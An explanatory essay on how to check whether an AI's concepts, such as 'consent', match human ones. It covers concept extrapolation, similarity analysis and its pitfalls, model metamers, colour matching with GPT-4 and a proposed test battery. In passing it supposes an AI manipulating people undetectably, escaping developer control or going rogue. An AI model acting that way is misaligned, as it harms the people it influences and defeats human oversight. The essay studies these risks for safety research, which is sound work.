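There can be very many candidate features. Armstrong describes pictures that show either one handwritten zero above another or a one above a one. A classifier could use the upper digit or the lower, which are the two features people see, but it could also use any curve of any digit, so there are hundreds of candidates. The AI can learn which of these matter from new pictures without labels. If some show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits, but if the halves of digits are swapped, a different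 distinction would be useful.

This improves on Sotala's proposal when a person can settle which candidate is right, because the AI can show her the candidates and ask. She can choose between a smile and a printed word in a second. But with "betrayal" or "consent", the candidates may differ only in cases she has never thought about and has no settled view on. Armstrong doesn't claim that there is one true set of human values for an AI to find. He thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, so researchers will learn more from experiments.

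### Extending concepts as people would

When people aren't sure how a concept applies to a new case, they sometimes do philosophy, adjusting their intuitions about particular cases and a general principle until the two fit. In 2026 Carlsmith, by then at Anthropic but again speaking only for himself, argued that advanced AI will have to do this too, in a way that people would endorse.

Carlsmith calls this "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy, because there may be no correct answer. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and perhaps nothing outside human psychology makes one of those ways right. They may still want an AI to reason about the question as they do. The AI would then need something more like an upbringing in human habits of reflection than training in mathematics,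 where different kinds of mind might be expected to agree. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to reason this way, but worries more about whether it will be disposed to.

He also thinks people can exaggerate the problem. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or escaping its developers' control, are plainly wrong. An AI that isn't trying to seize power can often just ask when it is unsure. Many mistakes about borderline cases do limited damage, partly because the features that make a case borderline also tend to make it matter less. For example, someone who values life doesn't need to worry much about whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive.

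Carlsmith's main example of a concept that does need care is manipulation. A superintelligent AI will constantly influence people in ways they can't follow, and it has to tell honest persuasion from manipulation in cases no human has considered. Asking people whether the AI has manipulated them is little use, since someone it has successfully manipulated will probably say no. This is an important exception to his earlier argument that "schmonesty" may be good enough. He accepts that an AI has to be considerably more human-like where the difficult cases are also the dangerous ones.

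He suggests first building AI that doesn't go rogue, then using it to help with the harder questions. One reader worried that AI might overtake people at most things while its philosophy remains poor or distorted, and that by then it might be too late to stop. People might still be able to stop if the AI recognised how bad its philosophy was and what would follow from that, but the reader expected it to be bad at recognising this too.

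## Can anyone verify that two concept spaces match?

An AI that extends its concepts badly may also be a poor judge of how well it extends them, so people need some way to check its concepts. In 2015 Sotala suggested a check based on a method from neuroscience. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) explains the method with apples and bananas. Researchers scan people's brains while they look at the two fruits, and train a classifier to identify the fruit from the scan. They then give the classifier scans of people touching the fruits. If it can still identify the fruit, the brain patterns for seeing and touching a banana have something in common.

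Shinkareva's experiment with tools and dwellings used words and drawings in the same way, and a classifier trained on the other participants could decode the brain activity of 8 of the 12. Kaplan and colleagues report that decoding worked in both directions, but more accurately from words to drawings than the reverse. In an earlier experiment, described in *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States* (2008), Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues could tell which of ten drawings, such as a hammer or a castle, a person was looking at. They identified the category more accurately than the individual drawing.

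Sotala wanted to go on to translate between a person's brain activity and an AI's internal states. A classifier can't do this directly. Each number in a scan describes a voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and one person's voxels correspond roughly to another's. But no voxel corresponds to unit 17 of a neural network. Researchers would first have to fit a translation, such as a matrix $M$ for which

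$$Mv_i\approx h_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the AI's vector for concept $i$ and $h_i$ is the person's brain pattern for it. They would then translate the AI's vectors for 50 other concepts and check whether each one landed closest to the right brain pattern. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

If the translation did much better than that, the person and the AI would have to arrange these concepts in related ways, since there would otherwise be no reason for a translation fitted to some concepts to work for others. But success would not be enough to establish that the two concept systems were highly similar, though Sotala thought it probably would be. Kaplan and colleagues warn that if one object attracts more attention than another, whether people see or hear it, a classifier may detect only the difference in attention. A translation that worked for "threat" and "gift" might likewise capture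 little more than how alarming each one is.

Failure to find a match would be hard to interpret too. In a 2008 study that Kaplan and colleagues describe, people made and watched the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors. Using activity from one brain region, a classifier could tell the signs apart both when people made them and when they watched them, but a classifier trained on one could not identify the signs in the other. Another team later found a match between making and watching in the same region, perhaps because it chose voxels in a better way.

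The result most relevant to values comes from a study cited by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the brain patterns for emotions were similar whether people saw a face, saw a body posture or heard a voice. But recognising that someone sounds afraid is much simpler than recognising that they agreed to something out of fear.

### Five wrong concepts in a thousand

A high score can be misleading because it is an average. Suppose a person and an AI arrange 1,000 concepts identically, except for five that the AI places at random. The five misplaced concepts appear in $5\times995+10=4{,}985$ of the $1000\times999/2=499{,}500$ pairs, or about 1%. The correlation between the two similarity matrices would be about 0.99, and the nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$ would be about 0.985. Most researchers would be very pleased with these scores, but the five misplaced concepts could be important ones,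 such as "consent", "threat", "bribe", "betrayal" and "pain".

The critic in the exchange about trees and betrayal similarly argued that a small fraction of mismatched concepts could make an AI much harder to keep safe. Researchers can easily address this particular problem by calculating a separate score for each concept, using only the pairs that include it, and reporting the worst scores as well as the average. In the earlier example, the separate scores revealed the problem with "bribe".

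### Agreeing for different reasons

Separate scores don't help if the test items are badly chosen. Suppose a person scores a pair of acts 1 if both are harmful or both are harmless, and 0 otherwise, while a machine scores them the same way by whether they are illegal. If the test consists of robbery, assault, a gift and an apology, the two similarity matrices are identical, because the harmful acts are also the illegal ones. If assault is then replaced with cheating on a spouse (harmful, but legal in many countries) and the apology with a harmless parking offence, the person pairs robbery with cheating, while the machine pairs it with the parking offence. The correlation falls from 1 to −0.5, even though both still use the same scoring rules.

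*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two systems can have similar similarity matrices even when they compare objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues constructed one system that compares objects by the straight-line distance between them and another that compares them by the angle. The systems' matrices were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, where the two measures happened to agree, but had a low correlation for a set of dogs and aeroplanes. The researchers call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect". They argue that it is likely in practice because the collections researchers commonly use have categories nested within categories. Animals differ from vehicles in shape, texture and background, so two systems can separate them equally well using different features.

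*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many pairs of small networks and warns that similarity scores can also mislead when some features affect the representations much more than others. If almost all of the variation in a network's vectors comes from whether a situation involves money, a similarity score will barely reflect how the network represents threats, even if it uses both features in its decisions.

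Comparisons based on predicting brain activity have the same problem. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined a benchmark that ranks vision networks partly by how well they predict brain recordings, and concluded that prediction accuracy is not a good measure of similarity. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* adds that networks with high similarity scores still don't explain the results of most psychology experiments on vision.

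### Pictures that expose the difference

Researchers can look for hidden differences by designing test items to reveal them. One kind is the metamer, a term from the study of colour for a stimulus that looks identical to a physically different one. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light because both affect the eye's cones in the same way.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between artificial and biological neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for different inputs that a neural network represents in nearly the same way. They recorded a network's internal state for a natural picture or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same state. When they matched a late layer of the network, people often couldn't recognise the result, called a model metamer, even though the network represented it almost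 exactly like the original. Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, so each network had its own peculiarities. A comparison that used only natural pictures would have missed these differences.

An adversarial example is roughly the opposite, a change that people barely notice but that alters the network's answer. Very small changes can do this because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. For tiny changes $\delta_i$ to these numbers, the network's score for "dog" changes by about

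$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is how strongly the score responds to number $i$. Suppose every $w_i$ is either 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change goes in the direction that lowers the score, the total effect is about −15. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically only about 0.04.

So a tester could try millions of random changes without finding a problem that a deliberate search would find at once. Unaltered pictures can cause such errors too. One network mistook the dark, shiny stone in some ordinary photographs for a sea lion.

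People have weaknesses of this kind too, such as optical illusions. For language models, the changes would be to words instead of pixels. A metamer for "consent" would be a story that an AI represents just as it represents free agreement, but in which people immediately see coercion. Finding one would be more worrying than a low average score, because it would show exactly what the AI had overlooked.

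### Cases nobody tried

Even a careful test covers only some cases. If someone checks 100 of the 1,000 concepts at random, there is a 59% chance that the sample will include none of the five misplaced ones. Checking all 1,000 solves that problem, but each concept applies to an unlimited number of situations. If an AI agrees with people about consent in all of 3,000 randomly chosen situations, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in such situations is below about 0.1%. Even that rate may be too high if the AI searches through many plans, as the schmonesty example showed.

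The estimate also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Sucholutsky and Griffiths recommend measuring the match across diverse domains, and give results for pitch, loudness, timbre, colours, consonants and taste. These six cover a good range of perception, but we can't learn from them how a model would judge a bribe. Sotala's flat creatures had the same problem with their rectangle.

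### When a low score is misleading

Low scores can also be wrong. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four sensors that cover a circle, which could stand for any quantity that comes back to where it started, such as hue. Each sensor responds most strongly at one point and not at all a quarter of a circle or more away. Suppose the test hues are red, yellow, green and blue, spaced evenly around the circle. If the sensors are centred on these hues, each hue activates one sensor, and the similarity between any two hues is 0. If all four sensors are turned by an eighth of a circle, each hue activates two sensors and shares one with each of its neighbours. The similarity between neighbours is then 0.5, compared with 1 for a hue and itself.

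Both arrangements contain the same information, and a simple formula can recover the hue from either, but comparing their similarity matrices would make them look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the two are equivalent only for tasks that treat all points on the circle alike. A task that gives red special significance could favour one of them.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds a similar problem in simple networks that compute exactly the same function. When nothing further constrains their internal states, the correlation between their similarity matrices varies unpredictably as those states change. The correlation reliably indicates what the networks compute only if some constraint, such as keeping the weights small, leaves a single possible similarity matrix. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that networks that solve a hard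 task in a minimal way share a core geometry, although irrelevant parts of their representations, such as extra copies of some features, can completely hide it. Several procedures can remove those parts before the comparison.

Given these results, similarity scores are more useful for finding possible problems than for deciding whether a system passes. Researchers who get a surprisingly low score for "consent" should look at how the AI uses the concept before concluding that it has the wrong one.

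### Twenty-four ways to match a circle

All of these difficulties are practical, and better tests would reduce them. But what similarities can establish is also limited in principle. Suppose a person and a machine both have 12 hues spaced evenly around a circle like the hours on a clock, with the person's red at 12, yellow at 3, green at 6 and blue at 9. If we know only their two similarity matrices, we can't tell which of the machine's hues is the person's red.

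The matrices can't answer this. Rotating one circle by any number of hours leaves every similarity unchanged, which gives 12 possible matches. So does flipping the circle over and then rotating it, which gives another 12. If we number the hues from 0 to 11, with red at 0, the 24 matches are

$$h\mapsto \pm h+c \pmod{12},$$

where $c$ is any whole number from 0 to 11. All 24 would get a perfect score on any test that uses only similarities.

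We might then learn which of the machine's hues is red, perhaps because the person and the machine both respond to the same tomato. That would leave only two possible matches, the correct one and a mirror image that swaps yellow with blue. Learning which hue is green wouldn't help, because green is opposite red and stays in place in the mirror image. Learning which is yellow, or any other hue except green, would identify the correct match.

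A similar ambiguity would be more serious for values. Suppose five acts are evenly spaced along a line from cruel to kind. Reversing the line preserves every similarity between them, so someone who knew only the similarities could not tell which end was cruel. Knowing the position of any act except the middle one would resolve the ambiguity.

Quine went further in his argument about "gavagai", holding that two translations of a whole language could both fit everything its speakers would ever be disposed to say and still disagree with each other. Pointing wouldn't necessarily decide between them, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part of one. In the hue example, we assumed that the person and the machine were both responding to the tomato's colour, but the machine might have been responding to its shape.

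### Matching colours without labels

Real concept spaces are seldom perfectly regular. If the hues are unevenly spaced, most rotations and reflections change some of the similarities between them, so there may be only one good match. Researchers can then look for that match without being told which items correspond.

A method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport does this. Let $a_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ for a person, let $b_{kl}$ be the similarity of items $k$ and $l$ for a machine, and let $T_{ik}$ be how far the method matches the person's item $i$ with the machine's item $k$. The method searches for the match that minimises

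$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(a_{ij}-b_{kl})^2\,T_{ik}T_{jl}.$$

The sum is small if pairs of colours that the person finds similar correspond to pairs that the machine also treats as similar. The researchers reveal the labels only after the matching is done, then count how many colours the method matched correctly.

Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied this method to similarity judgements of 93 colours in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*. The colour space of people with normal colour vision matched GPT-4's very well, and GPT-3.5's less well. This is a much harder test than correlation, which can be high just because both systems separate reds from blues, whereas this method has to match each red to the right one among many others.

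The result suggests that the relations between colours are distinctive enough to identify individual colours, at least approximately. It doesn't show that GPT-4 experiences colour, and we can infer little from it about moral concepts. If moral concepts are also unevenly arranged, the same method might work for them, and a failure to match "consent" without labels would be a useful warning that the AI's concept may differ from ours.

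Language models also have an advantage over the machine with the unlabelled circle, because they use the same words as people. Each word is a possible reference point, so nobody has to guess which of a model's words corresponds to "red". Researchers still have to check whether the model applies the word to the same things as people do.

### Two robots and a moving object

In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) worked out when comparing two systems is enough and when they need a reference point outside themselves. He imagines an object moving towards a place where two robots must deal with it. One robot estimates the object's distance and speed, while the other directly estimates how long it will take to arrive. Both estimates can be converted into an arrival time, but comparing them gives the robots only the difference between the two times.

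Suppose one robot expects the object at second 5 and the other at second 3, a difference of 2 seconds. The difference would be the same if they expected it at seconds 6 and 4, so the comparison can't reveal an error that affects both equally. Such an error doesn't matter if the robots only have to act within a few seconds of each other, but if both have to be ready when the object arrives, they could agree perfectly and both be late.

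One extra fact solves the problem. Suppose the object passes a landmark a known time before it arrives. When the first robot sees this, it can work out its own error, $e_A$. The comparison supplies the difference $d$ between the two estimates, so the second robot's error is

$$e_B=e_A-d.$$

Mastrogiovanni calls such a fact a sensorimotor anchor. His general condition for doing without one is

$$\Omega_C(q)\subseteq[q]_\Theta.$$

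Here $q$ is the actual pair of estimates, $\Omega_C(q)$ contains the pairs that the comparison can't distinguish from it, and $[q]_\Theta$ contains the pairs that make no relevant difference to the task. So comparison is enough if the differences it can't detect don't matter to the task. Mastrogiovanni also proves a lower bound on how many independent measurements are needed when comparison isn't enough. For small changes, the bound is the number of independent ways the estimates can vary that affect the task but not the comparison. It is zero for robots that only have to act together and one for robots that have to meet the object on time.

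The clock of hues is similar. A machine that only has to lay out coloured tiles so that similar hues touch can use any of the 24 matches. To stop at a red light, it needs a reference point that identifies red. This also identifies green, which is opposite red, so the machine can go at a green light. It needs a second reference point only for the yellow light, because yellow and blue could still be swapped.

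This also gives a practical answer to Quine. If two interpretations of a word would never lead an AI to act differently, it may not matter which is right. A hunter who wants dinner, for example, needn't decide whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". But it is hard to know that two interpretations will never lead to different actions. Mastrogiovanni considers one fixed task at a time, and accepts that a distinction irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. A general-purpose AI has many tasks, some of which nobody has thought of yet, so it will need more reference points than either robot.

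The work is also entirely theoretical, and Mastrogiovanni analysed two versions of one simple example. It assumes that there is already a way to convert the two representations into comparable quantities, but finding one is most of the difficulty with a concept like betrayal.

### A body or a reference point?

Mastrogiovanni writes about robots, and he requires anchors to come from their senses and actions. But the mathematics requires only a measurement that separates the cases the comparison leaves open, so an AI wouldn't need a body to use an anchor. A time signal sent by radio would work as well as a landmark, and a program without a body could receive it. The two robots don't need similar bodies either, since the example works because they perceive the object differently.

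So this is a reason for an AI to share reference points with people, not for it to have a human-like body. A body is one good way to get many of them, since a robot that lives among people constantly encounters the same cups, doors and faces they do. For an AI that works with text, the reference points could be particular events that people have described in detail and agree about.

The reference points for pain are less clear. If two interpretations of "painful" led to different actions and only the feeling of pain could tell them apart, an AI would need to feel pain. The study of people who cannot feel pain gives some reason to doubt that the feeling is necessary, although they judged others' pain less well when they couldn't see how the victim reacted. A good set of reference points should therefore include injuries that victims hid at the time and described later.

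### A demanding test for "consent"

Brain scans are too coarse to check a concept like consent at present, and similarity scores alone are too easy to pass. Researchers could set a much harder test by combining methods that already exist:

1. **Write cases in pairs.** Each pair differs in a single fact. In some pairs the fact matters, such as a threat made an hour before someone says yes. In others it doesn't, such as whether the person says "yes" or "fine, go ahead". An AI that relies on polite wording will then give the wrong answers, however well wording and consent go together in ordinary text.
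2. **Include reference cases.** Some of the cases should be real ones in which the people involved later explained whether they had felt free to refuse. The AI should see only what an observer could have known at the time.
3. **Search for failures.** People and other AI systems should try to invent cases that the AI gets wrong, including stories that it represents almost identically but that people judge differently. New participants should then judge these cases without knowing the AI's answers.
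4. **Look inside the AI.** Researchers should train a classifier on the AI's internal states for medical cases and try it on cases about work, property and sex. If it still separates real consent from giving in, they should alter the states it relies on and check whether the AI's decisions change as they would if the facts had changed.
5. **Give it work to do.** The AI should plan real tasks in which consent matters but nobody mentions it, because models rate a feeling that somebody names much better than they bring it up themselves. The tasks should resemble its ordinary work closely enough that it can't easily recognise a test.

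The fourth step is the closest practical equivalent of Sotala's translation test. It applies cross-classification within the AI, where the units stay the same from one case to the next, so there is no need to match units with voxels. Altering the internal states also tests whether the AI uses the concept when it decides what to do, which no similarity score can show.

People will disagree about some of the cases. Researchers should keep these cases and not settle them by majority vote, since an AI that is certain where people are divided has also misunderstood something. They can check whether the AI recognises that the case is disputed and asks before it acts.

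Each kind of case should get a separate score, and the AI should pass only if its worst score is good enough. An AI that is right about 99% of surgical patients but only 70% of employees whose boss has asked them for a favour could have a high average, but it should not be allowed to manage staff.
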